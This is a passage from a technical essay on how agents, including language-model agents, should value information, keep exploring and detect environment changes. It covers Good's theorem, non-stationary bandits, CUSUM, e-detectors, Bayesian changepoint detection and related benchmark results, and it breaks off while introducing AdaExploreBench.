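Lindley designed his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge. When an agent has to act, it needs the value of information, which counts only evidence that could change what it does. Suppose a bug came from one of two recent changes to the code, and the agent is going to undo both. Finding out which change caused the bug would provide a full bit of information but have no value for this decision.

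A check can also be valuable even if it provides very little information. Suppose an agent has 1% credence that a deployment will delete a customer's data. Even a perfect check has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits. If a safe deployment earns $10 and a deletion costs $500, the agent expects to earn $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 500 = 4.90$ dollars by deploying without the check. With the check, the agent would deploy only when deployment is safe, and would expect to earn $9.90. The check is therefore worth $5.

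In *Expected value of information*, Tomasik (2007) warns against defining the value of information as the change in an agent's expected value when it learns something. If a check finds a problem, the agent's expected earnings may fall from $4.90 to zero, even though the check has just saved it $500. The agent should use its new credences to compare what it will do now with what it would have done without the check.

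I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The idea is older. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that appeared sixty years after his death, had already proved that free information pays in expectation, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931. If $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ are the possible results and $U(a \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given result $E_k$, then

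$$\max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\, U(a \mid E_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_a U(a \mid E_k).$$

If an agent looks before acting, it can pick the best action for each possible result instead of one action for all of them. It could still pick the action it would have chosen without looking, so looking can't lower its expected utility. Looking raises expected utility if some possible result would make a different action better.

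*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what its proof assumes. The observation must be free, and making it must not affect whether the available actions succeed. Trying the key in the locked-chest game violates the first condition because it uses up an attempt. The agent must also expect to respond well to what it learns. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents that use Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. But some models in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues misread a tool's output, and a model that expects to do so may have good reason to decline even a free tool call.

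Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a fair coin landed heads, and its credence that a stranger owns a dog is the whole range from 0 to 1. It then learns that either both claims are true or both are false. Its credence in heads now covers the whole range too, and a cautious agent about to bet on the coin might prefer not to have learned this.

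### Searching for surprises

An agent exploring a dataset without a particular question can't calculate the value of information, because it has no decision for the information to improve. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead had an agent look for results that would surprise it. Bayesian surprise measures how much a result changes the agent's credences, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average Bayesian surprise over the possible results is the expected information gain.

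The researchers asked GPT-4o several times whether a hypothesis was true, before and after showing it the results of an analysis, and turned the counts into Beta distributions. For example, 8 "true" answers out of 10 before the analysis and 1 out of 10 afterwards would move the distribution from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(10, 12), and its mean from 75% to 45%. A result counted as a surprise only if the mean crossed 50%. The search favoured lines of investigation that had already produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones.

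With a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, the search for Bayesian surprise found 5 to 29% more surprises than the other search methods. To check whether people would agree, the researchers had annotators with graduate degrees in science and technology rate 1,620 hypotheses. They were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses from this search, but by only 11 to 21% when the search was instead rewarded for results the model directly called surprising, interesting or useful.

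But the annotators' average rating for usefulness was between 0.78 and 0.80 whichever reward guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that usefulness is too subjective to measure well this way. Still, the ratings give no evidence that searching for surprises finds more useful results. A model with poor prior credences will also find many surprises that teach an expert nothing.

### Beliefs that prevent their own testing

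An agent's choices determine which of its mistakes it can discover. Suppose it can run jobs on server A, which it knows completes 60% of jobs, or on a new server B, which actually completes 80%. The agent starts with a Beta(2, 1) distribution over B's success rate, so it expects B to complete two thirds of its jobs and tries B first. The first job has a 20% chance of failing. If it does, the agent correctly lowers its estimate for B to 50% and returns to A. An agent that always picks the server with the higher estimate will never use B again, because it learns nothing about B from running jobs on A. Later failures can also push the estimate for B below 60%. In total, this agent permanently abandons the better server about 32% of the time, assuming it stays with B when the estimates are equal.

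If the agent had overestimated B, it would have kept using B and corrected its estimate after seeing B fail. An underestimate can last much longer, because an agent that avoids B doesn't collect the evidence that would correct it.

The agent can work out from its credences whether to try B again. It expects B to succeed 50% of the time and A 60%, so using B for the next job loses 0.1 expected successes. If that job succeeds, the estimate for B rises to 60%, so using B for a second job loses nothing. There is a 30% chance that both jobs succeed, which would raise the estimate to 67% and gain 0.067 expected successes on every later job. With eight or more jobs left, the expected gain is larger than the loss. An agent that considered only the value of the next result would miss this, because a single success only brings B level with A.

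In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes when they tested language-model agents on 20 text games. They wrote the games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules, such as an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row and could carry over what they had learned. In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems. One Claude Opus 5 agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. It later wrote in its notes never to attempt any fusion of gems at that level or the next, which ruled out combinations it had never tried. Another agent decided after a failed fusion that its list of recipes was complete, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791.

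Both agents turned a single failure into a general rule and then stopped testing it. *EvoBelief*, a 2026 system for agents that learn from experience, addresses this by letting a claim change a plan only if the claim has been validated and has a stated scope. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the original results so that an agent can reconsider the rule. Their evidence that full records work better than summaries is mixed. With Kimi K3, keeping the complete history gave the highest peak scores of the six memory methods they compared, but with Opus 5, two methods that summarised experience did better.

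The researchers also compared agents with college students. On games that did not change between attempts, the similarity between consecutive action sequences was 0.54 for the three best players of each game and 0.66 for agents running on Opus 5. After a drop in score, the players set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. That difference could easily be chance, and the researchers had selected the players for their high scores. One of the six agent methods kept no memory between attempts, which may have made the agents more repetitive.

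The best student at each game reached a peak score of 84 out of 100 on average, slightly above the best agent's 82. But each was the best of 21 to 30 students, and students overall averaged only 44, lower than ten of the eleven models in the main comparison. People also stop testing. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, the two best players ran dozens of tests in the first two rounds and almost none in the last two. One Opus 5 agent used algebra to check whether any other model would fit its data equally well.

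### Why testing must continue in a changing world

In a fixed environment, an agent can test an apparently inferior option less and less often. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. A standard method adds a bonus, larger for rarely tried options, to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. If the options' average rewards differ by a fixed amount, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds grows only as fast as $\log T$.

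This is too little testing if the rewards can change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that, roughly, a method with regret $R$ in a fixed environment can have regret of order $T/R$ when rewards change abruptly. Suppose the agent tries an inferior option $N$ times in $T$ rounds. The average gap between tries is $T/N$ rounds, and if the option becomes the best one during a gap, the agent won't notice until it tries the option again. A method with regret of order $\log T$ in a fixed environment can therefore have regret of order $T/\log T$ after a change. The best compromise is to test about $\sqrt{T}$ times, which gives regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ in either case.

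Old evidence also delays an agent's response to change. In one simulation, an option's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. The standard method detected the rise quickly because it had tried the option so rarely that the option's exploration bonus was still large. After the fall, the method took a very long time to return to the best option, probably because the many earlier successes kept its estimate for the other option high. Using only recent results, or giving older ones less weight, solved this problem. If the number of changes $\Upsilon$ is known in advance, using a window of recent results achieves regret of order $\sqrt{\Upsilon T \log T}$ over $T$ rounds.

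Rewards can also drift gradually. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limited the total amount of change by a variation budget $V_T$, which adds up the largest change in any option's average reward at each step. With $K$ options, the lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

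The proof divides time into blocks and, in each one, makes a randomly chosen option slightly better than the others. The advantage is barely too small for the agent to identify that option before the block ends, so the agent loses a little reward in every block and has to start learning again in the next. Longer blocks give the agent more time to learn, but shorter blocks use up the variation budget faster. The formula comes from the block length that makes the agent lose the most.

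| Environment | Order of the lowest achievable regret | For a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a clear best option | $\log T$ | 14 |
| A few abrupt changes | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Any changes within a fixed budget | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Budget that grows in proportion to time | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The average loss per round shrinks towards zero in the first three cases but not in the last, however long the agent runs. Besbes and colleagues describe a choice between remembering and forgetting, since an estimate from few results is noisy and one from many may be out of date. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that resetting periodically, using a sliding window and discounting old results all achieve the best possible order of total loss under a variation budget.

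An agent can use change-detection statistics to decide when to test more, but they require fresh results from the option that may have changed. Language-model agents seem to need help with this testing, since *AdaExploreBench* (2026) found that eight leading models still had trouble exploring on their own and adapting to unannounced changes.

### When to stop inquiring

More evidence is worth getting if the chance that it changes the action, multiplied by the average saving when it does, exceeds the time and other resources needed to get it. Suppose the coding agent is two-thirds confident that the interface has changed, and either mistake (rewriting the calls unnecessarily or leaving them broken) would waste an hour. Without more evidence, it should rewrite them. The one-third chance that this is unnecessary gives an expected loss of 20 minutes, which is the most that more evidence could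 save on average. Printing the version number takes a second, so the agent should do it. If that isn't possible, it shouldn't wait half an hour for the library's maintainer to reply, unless it has other work to do in the meantime.

Now suppose an unnecessary rewrite would waste 30 hours by corrupting stored data. Without more evidence, the agent's best action is to leave the calls alone, but that has an expected loss of 40 minutes, so asking the maintainer becomes worthwhile. Waiting also makes sense when an answer will arrive anyway, for example from a nightly test run, and the delay does little harm.

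Overconfidence leads agents to stop gathering evidence too early. In the patch reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 27% chance of failure on average, when the real chance was 65%. If its default was to submit the patch, that estimate would put the value of a perfect check at less than half its true value.

It might help to make an agent review its hypotheses and evidence before it settles on an answer. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a scaffold that records an agent's hypotheses, how confident it is in each, the results for and against them, and the questions still unresolved. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it generates four and picks the one that seems most likely to improve its understanding. When it first submits an answer, it sees the whole record and can confirm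 the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

On NewtonBench, where agents run experiments to discover altered laws of physics, EpiCompass raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 47% to 61%. A rival method that tried to refute each hypothesis before submission reached 54%. Removing the credences from EpiCompass lowered accuracy to 58%. Also removing the final check lowered it to 55%, and then removing the choice among hypotheses lowered it to 48%. The order of removal may have affected the size of each drop.

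Yu and colleagues also counted errors in 243 runs. Cases in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Failures to explore widely enough fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, a difference of about five runs. Recording the open questions seems to have helped the agent more with revising its existing hypotheses than with looking in new places.

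## How can an agent tell bad luck from a changed world?

Whenever a familiar action fails, the agent has to weigh bad luck against an environment change. In the locked-chest game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the key fails 20% of the time in a normal lock and always in a changed one. If $\nu$ is the share of chests with a changed lock, the agent's credence in a change after $k$ failures in a row should be

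$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the lock has changed, in which case $k$ failures are certain. The second term below the line is the probability that the lock is normal and the key jammed $k$ times. The earlier example used a prior of 5%. With a prior of 30%, the credence is much higher after the first failure:

| Failures so far | Credence in a changed lock, 5% prior | 30% prior |
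|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 68% |
| 2 | 57% | 91% |
| 3 | 87% | 98% |

For a last attempt, the hammer is the better choice when the agent's credence is above 44%, so an agent with a 30% prior should switch after one failure instead of two. The agent doesn't need to know the prior precisely, since switching after two failures is right for any prior between about 3% and 14%.

The chest is easier than most real cases because the lock either changed before the agent arrived or not at all, and the agent knows exactly how a changed lock behaves. A coding agent that calls the same tool all day doesn't know when the tool might change or how well it would work afterwards.

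### Which changes show up without feedback?

An agent can see some changes before it learns whether its answers were right. For example, an agent might sort customers' messages into urgent and routine, where $x$ is the message and $y$ is whether it really was urgent.

| What changes | Example | Visible from the messages alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(x)$ | More customers write about billing, but billing messages are as likely to be urgent as before | Yes |
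| The frequency of outcomes, $P(y)$ | An outage makes urgent messages more common, but urgent messages read the same as before | Yes, if the way each kind of message reads stays the same |
| The relation, $P(y \mid x)$ | The company decides that billing complaints now count as urgent | No, if the messages themselves stay the same |

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" or "covariate shift", a change in how often each outcome occurs "label shift", and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "real drift" or "concept drift". *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a detector that doesn't see outcomes can find a change in this relation only if the inputs change too.

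The agent can't get around this limit by checking its own confidence. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank shares, proves that no statistic built from a fixed model's error predictions for each input can detect a change better than chance if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The model calculates those predictions from the inputs, and the inputs look the same as before. A message sorter that was 90% confident about billing complaints will still be 90% confident after the company changes its policy.

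An agent can detect label shift if it makes an extra assumption. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained in August to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in 5% of patients one week in January. Assuming pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the disease must have become more common.

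The same assumption lets an agent estimate the new frequency. If the message sorter flags 90% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones, and urgent messages make up a share $q$ of the total, it will flag a share $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$. If it flags 42% of this week's messages, $q$ must be 40%. This works even with a poor sorter, as long as it flags urgent messages at a different rate from routine ones. But if customers have learned that writing "URGENT" gets a faster reply, the sorter will flag more messages even though no more of them are urgent, and the estimate will be wrong. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

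Once outcomes arrive, the agent can count its mistakes, but more mistakes don't always mean the relation has changed. The agent may be getting harder messages. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the connection between a model's errors and real drift as vague, and advises against relying on errors alone to monitor an environment.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) trains two classifiers to distinguish old cases from recent ones. One receives only the inputs, and the other also receives the outcomes. If the first succeeds, the inputs have changed. If the second does better than the first, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When old and recent inputs barely overlap, the method reports that it can't determine whether the relation still holds, because there are too few similar cases to compare.

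Oda tested this on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, most with a change halfway through. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every change in the relation. Detectors that monitored only errors also raised alarms when just the inputs had changed. The two-classifier method had no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses in 30, though with only 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. It was slow, taking 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. Oda's version of a rival method, WATCH, found one abrupt rule change within about 50 cases but missed three of five subtler changes.

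The right response depends on the kind of change. After the abrupt rule change, retraining the model raised its accuracy from 60% to 86%. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases but raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Slow feedback also delays the diagnosis. When outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, the method detected changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes exactly 1,000 cases later, but it detected input changes as quickly as before.

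### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple detector in 1954, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Suppose a tool normally succeeds on 90% of calls, and the agent wants to know if that falls to 50%. A failure is five times as probable after the change (0.5 against 0.1), and a success is 0.56 times as probable (0.5 against 0.9). CUSUM adds up the natural logarithms of these likelihood ratios:

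1. Start the sum at 0.
2. After a failure, add $\ln 5 = 1.61$. After a success, subtract 0.59.
3. If the sum has fallen below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 4.

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | failure | success | success | success | failure | success | failure | failure |
| Sum | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.63 | 4.24 |

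Three successes cancel the failure at call 2, but the three failures among the last four calls set off the alarm. The reset in step 3 matters because the agent doesn't know when the change will come. Without the reset, a thousand early successes would lower the sum to about −590, and the tool could then fail hundreds of times before the sum recovered.

While the tool works normally, the sum tends to fall, by an average of 0.37 per call before any reset. After the change, it rises by an average of

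$$0.5 \times 1.61 - 0.5 \times 0.59 = 0.51$$

per call, so it takes about $4/0.51$, or 8 calls, to reach the threshold. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old behaviour, which measures how easy they are to tell apart. If the success rate fell only to 85%, the divergence would be 0.012, and a detector designed for that fall would need more than 300 calls.

A lower threshold would give a faster alarm but more false ones. With a threshold of $b$, false alarms are at least $e^b$ calls apart on average:

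| Threshold | Typical delay after the change | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 calls | at least 7 calls |
| 4 | 8 calls | at least 55 calls |
| 6 | 12 calls | at least 403 calls |
| 8 | 16 calls | at least 2,981 calls |

Raising the threshold by two units delays detection by only four more calls, but multiplies the guaranteed average time between false alarms by more than seven. The true average is longer than the guaranteed one. In this example, it is more than 300 calls with a threshold of 4. An agent should choose the threshold by weighing the harm of a needless investigation against the harm of using a broken tool for a few more calls.

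No other detector can improve much on this trade-off. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, he was the first to study the problem without assuming anything about when the change comes. In 1971 he proposed judging a detector by its average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the most unhelpful run of results. For CUSUM, the worst case is that the sum is at 0 when the tool changes.

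Lorden proved that as false alarms become rarer, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the best achievable delay approaches 1. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, though the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states this result for a slightly modified version. Both results assume that calls are independent, that the agent knows both success rates, and that it has no idea when a change is likely. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) suggests that describing more accurately when changes can occur should allow faster detection. For example, a coding agent that knows a library's release dates could lower its threshold after each release.

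### Betting that the world has changed

The guarantee about false alarms comes from an argument about betting. Imagine a gambler who stakes a new dollar before every call that the tool has changed, and leaves all earlier winnings in play. A failure multiplies the money in play by 5, and a success multiplies it by 5/9. If the tool still succeeds 90% of the time, these are fair bets, because

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} = 1.$$

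On average, then, the gambler holds as many dollars as there have been calls. If the gambler stops on reaching $e^4$, about $55, the average number of calls before stopping must be at least 55. The CUSUM sum is the logarithm of the most successful dollar's current value. That value can't exceed the gambler's total, so CUSUM can't raise an alarm before the gambler reaches $55.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this argument into a general method. An e-detector is a running total that starts at zero and never goes negative. As long as nothing has changed, its average is no greater than the number of observations, whenever the observer stops. Raising an alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps false alarms at least $1/\alpha$ observations apart on average. This guarantee requires only that the bets be fair, or unfavourable to the gambler, while the old conditions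 hold. The observations don't have to be independent, and the observer doesn't need to know what happens after a change.

If the agent doesn't know how badly the tool will do after a change, the gambler can split each dollar equally between three bets, designed for success rates of 80%, 50% and 10%. If the rate falls to 50%, the middle bet has to grow three times as much to reach the threshold alone, because it started with only a third of the money. This takes about two more calls.

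Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that did badly in the 2010–11 season. They took the team's average point difference before any change to be −1 or lower, and looked for a rise to above +1. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and set the threshold so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

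A long average time between false alarms can be misleading. A detector that has a 50% chance of a false alarm on the first call, and otherwise waits until call 2,000, averages about 1,000 calls before a false alarm, but it would be useless to an agent. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors can't behave like this. If the threshold is $b$, the probability of a false alarm in the first $t$ observations is at most $t/b$. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first ten calls is at most 1%.

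### How long has the world been the same?

An alarm doesn't show the agent what to expect next. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give a method that does, by spreading the agent's credence over possible answers to the question of how long ago the last change was. They call the number of observations since the last change the run length. The agent also needs a hazard rate $H$, the probability that the environment changes in the next time step. After each observation $x_t$, it does the following:

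1. For each possible run length $r$, calculate how probable $x_t$ was given only the last $r$ observations.
2. Multiply the credence in that run length by this probability.
3. Move a share $H$ of each result to a run length of 0, and the rest to $r+1$.
4. Rescale all the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the two parts of the third step are

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; P(x_t \mid r)\,(1-H),$$

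$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; P(x_t \mid r)\, H.$$

To predict the next observation, the agent makes one prediction for each run length and averages them by credence. Suppose a tool has succeeded on 17 of 18 calls, and the agent is sure that it didn't change during them. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, the agent gives the next call a 10% chance of failing if the tool stays the same. If the tool has just changed, the agent knows nothing about its new success rate and gives a failure a 50% chance. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, one failure makes the odds of a change $0.01 \times 0.5$ to $0.99 \times 0.1$, which is a credence of 5%. If the failures continue, the credence rises quickly:

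| Hazard rate | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures | 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 21% | 53% | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

After four failures, the agent with the middle hazard rate gives the next call a 29% chance of success. An agent that assumed the tool could never change would give it 75%.

If the hazard rate is set too high, the agent abandons a good tool after two unlucky calls, and if it is set too low, the agent keeps attributing repeated failures to bad luck. The agent can often estimate the rate roughly from past changes. For example, a library that has changed its interface 12 times in a year has a hazard rate of about 1 in 30 per day. The rate can also depend on the time since the last change, as when a service changes its passwords every 90 days.

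The hazard rate also limits how certain the agent can remain. For a source that can switch back and forth between two states, *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the rule

$$L_n = \psi(L_{n-1}, H) + \text{LLR}_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the log-odds that the source is in the first state after $n$ observations, and $\text{LLR}_n$ is the logarithm of the newest likelihood ratio. The function $\psi$ allows for a possible switch since the last observation. It turns a credence $p$ in one state into $p(1-H) + (1-p)H$ before the next piece of evidence arrives. With a hazard rate of 5%, even an agent that was certain drops to 95%. With a hazard rate of 50%, it always drops to 50%, because old evidence says nothing about the present state.

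Adams and MacKay tested their method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, setting the hazard rate to 1 in 250. The most probable run length dropped to zero where the measurements jumped, and the predictions became less certain just afterwards. In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), an agent uses the same calculation to choose among actions whose rewards may suddenly change.

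The method assumes that nothing learned before a change is useful after it. That may be reasonable for a new layer of rock, but version 3 of a library usually has a lot in common with version 2. An agent that discards everything it knew about version 2 will have to relearn most of it.

### How people learn when the world may change

Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain tracks two kinds of uncertainty separately. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as a key that jams one time in five. Unexpected uncertainty arises when results are too surprising for the familiar situation and suggest that it has changed. They suggested that acetylcholine signals the first kind and noradrenaline the second. (Both are chemicals that carry signals in the brain.)

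In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Timothy Behrens and his colleagues tested how people respond to the rate of change. Participants repeatedly chose between blue and green. For the first 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For the next 170, the colour that was correct 80% of the time switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. In the first phase, a good learner should average over many trials, because a single outcome is weak evidence. In the second, outcomes more than about 40 trials old come from before the latest switch, when the other colour was usually correct. The researchers found that people estimated the rate of change optimally and adjusted their decisions to match. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reflected this estimate.

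Matthew Nassar and colleagues introduced a task in 2010 in which people predict the next number in a sequence. The numbers vary around an average that occasionally jumps. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* describes a version with 30 participants, numbers from 0 to 300, a standard deviation of 5 or 10, and a 10% chance of a jump on each trial.

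*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a simple model of good performance on this task. The learner moves its prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error, where

$$\alpha = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\tau.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the probability that the average has just jumped, which is the model's version of unexpected uncertainty, and $\tau$ measures how unsure the learner still is about the average if there was no jump. After a jump the next number could be anything from 0 to 300, so with hazard rate $H$ and a prediction $B$, Bayes' rule gives

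$$\Omega = \frac{H/300}{H/300 + (1-H)\,N(x \mid B, \sigma^2)},$$

where $N(x \mid B, \sigma^2)$ is the normal density of the observed number $x$. Suppose the learner predicts 150, the standard deviation is 10, and $\tau$ is 0.1:

| Next number | Probability of a jump | Fraction of the error corrected | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1% | 0.11 | 150.5 |
| 180 | 46% | 0.51 | 165 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 200 |

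The learner nearly ignores a small error and starts again after a huge one. How it should respond to a given error also depends on how noisy the sequence is. If the number is 165, the probability of a jump is 3% with a standard deviation of 10, but 29% with a standard deviation of 5. The learner therefore can't tell whether an error is surprising unless it knows how much noise to expect.

People do roughly what the model recommends. In *Consistency within change*, 219 people did a version of the task twice. They corrected a larger fraction of their error when the average jumped, then a smaller fraction over the next few trials. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked either an average or a probability that could change suddenly. Their estimates correlated with the ideal estimates at 0.96 for the average and 0.80 for the probability.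 One likely reason is that a single number can reveal a large jump in an average, while a single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence about a probability. An agent that learns only whether a tool succeeded or failed faces the harder problem of estimating a probability.

The right response to a surprise also depends on the hazard rate. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, 78 people predicted whether the next tone would come from the left or right. The source switched sides at a hazard rate of 1%, 30% or 99% per trial, and 20% of tones came from the wrong side. Suppose a listener is sure the source was on the left, then hears a tone on the right. If the hazard rate is 1%, the odds that the source has moved are $0.01 \times 0.8$ to $0.99 \times 0.2$, so the listener should have only 4% credence that it has. If the hazard rate is 30%, the listener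 should have 63% credence and predict that the next tone will also come from the right.

### Slow changes and wrong baselines

These calculations are easiest for sudden changes. *DenDrift* (2021), a paper on detecting changes in the behaviour of computers on a network, distinguishes abrupt drift from two slower kinds. In gradual drift, old and new conditions alternate for a while, as when a website shows a new layout to some visitors before switching completely. In incremental drift, conditions pass through intermediate stages, as when a server slows down a little every day.

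An agent that compares recent results with slightly older ones may miss a slow decline. If a tool's success rate falls from 90% to 50% over 400 calls, the rate drops by about 5 percentage points from one block of 50 calls to the next. Chance alone often makes two such blocks differ by more than 8 points, so the agent would keep accepting the latest success rate as normal until the tool failed half the time.

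Comparing with a fixed baseline solves this problem, but the detector can still miss small changes. The sum in the CUSUM detector for a fall from 90% to 50% tends to rise only when the success rate is below 73%. If the rate drops to 80% and stays there, the sum still tends to fall, and the detector may not raise an alarm for a very long time. Adding a second detector designed for a smaller fall would help.

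An agent that overestimates the tool's normal success rate has the opposite problem and tends to detect changes that didn't happen. If the tool has only ever succeeded 70% of the time but the agent believes the normal rate is 90%, the sum tends to rise from the start. The detector will usually raise a false alarm within a few dozen calls, and another after every reset. Failures that come in runs can also cause false alarms. If a broken installation spoils several tasks in a row, three failures will set off the alarm, even if such runs have always happened from time to time. The betting guarantee doesn't require independent results, but the chance of success must be at least 90% whatever has just happened.

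An agent can continually forget old results instead of trying to detect a change. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) propose this in *The Silent Scholar Problem* for language-model agents that store their beliefs as Beta distributions. The agent multiplies its counts of successes and failures by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, before adding each new result. The total of the two counts then levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, equivalent to 100 observations for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

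Forgetting requires no alarm threshold and can follow slow changes, but it trades speed against noise. After a sudden fall from 90% to 50%, the estimate with $\gamma = 0.99$ takes about 69 calls to get halfway to the new rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes about 7, but the estimate typically varies by about 7 percentage points instead of 2 even when nothing changes. In effect, $\gamma$ is a fixed guess about how quickly the world changes. An agent can combine the two methods by normally using a long memory and discarding most of it after an alarm.

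### When the agent causes the change

An agent's own actions can change the results it gets. Suppose a coding agent starts sending requests to a server ten times as fast, and the server begins to reject half of them. The success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, so the CUSUM alarm is correct. But the agent would be wrong to conclude that someone has changed the server. Switching to a different server could cause the same problem there.

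The change may also be in the agent's own requests. If a tool handles easy files well, an agent may start giving it harder ones. The tool's success rate will then fall, even though it handles each kind of file as well as before. To avoid mistaking this for a change in the tool, the agent needs a separate baseline for each kind of file, or a prediction of how likely each call is to succeed.

Shin and colleagues allow for a change that depends on earlier observations, and even for an adversary who watches the data and chooses the worst moment. Their false-alarm guarantee still holds because it only covers the case where nothing changes. It doesn't identify what caused a real change.

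To find the cause, the agent can experiment with its own behaviour. It could assign each request at random to a fast or slow period and compare the success rates. If slow requests still succeed 90% of the time and fast ones only 50%, the speed is responsible. If both succeed half the time, either the server has changed or the effects of the earlier fast requests haven't worn off, for example because the server has temporarily blocked the agent. Sending a request from a different account would help to distinguish these two explanations.

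## Do current agents notice when the rules change?

A CUSUM detector takes only a few lines of code, but most language-model agents run without one. They have to notice a change from the results in their context, work out what changed, and then act differently.

### A hidden rule that changes partway through

*AdaExploreBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests this in 256 simulated jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent supervises factory production. For each work order, it sees eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the production line's output, and picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. A hidden rule that uses only three of the eight numbers determines what each action is worth.

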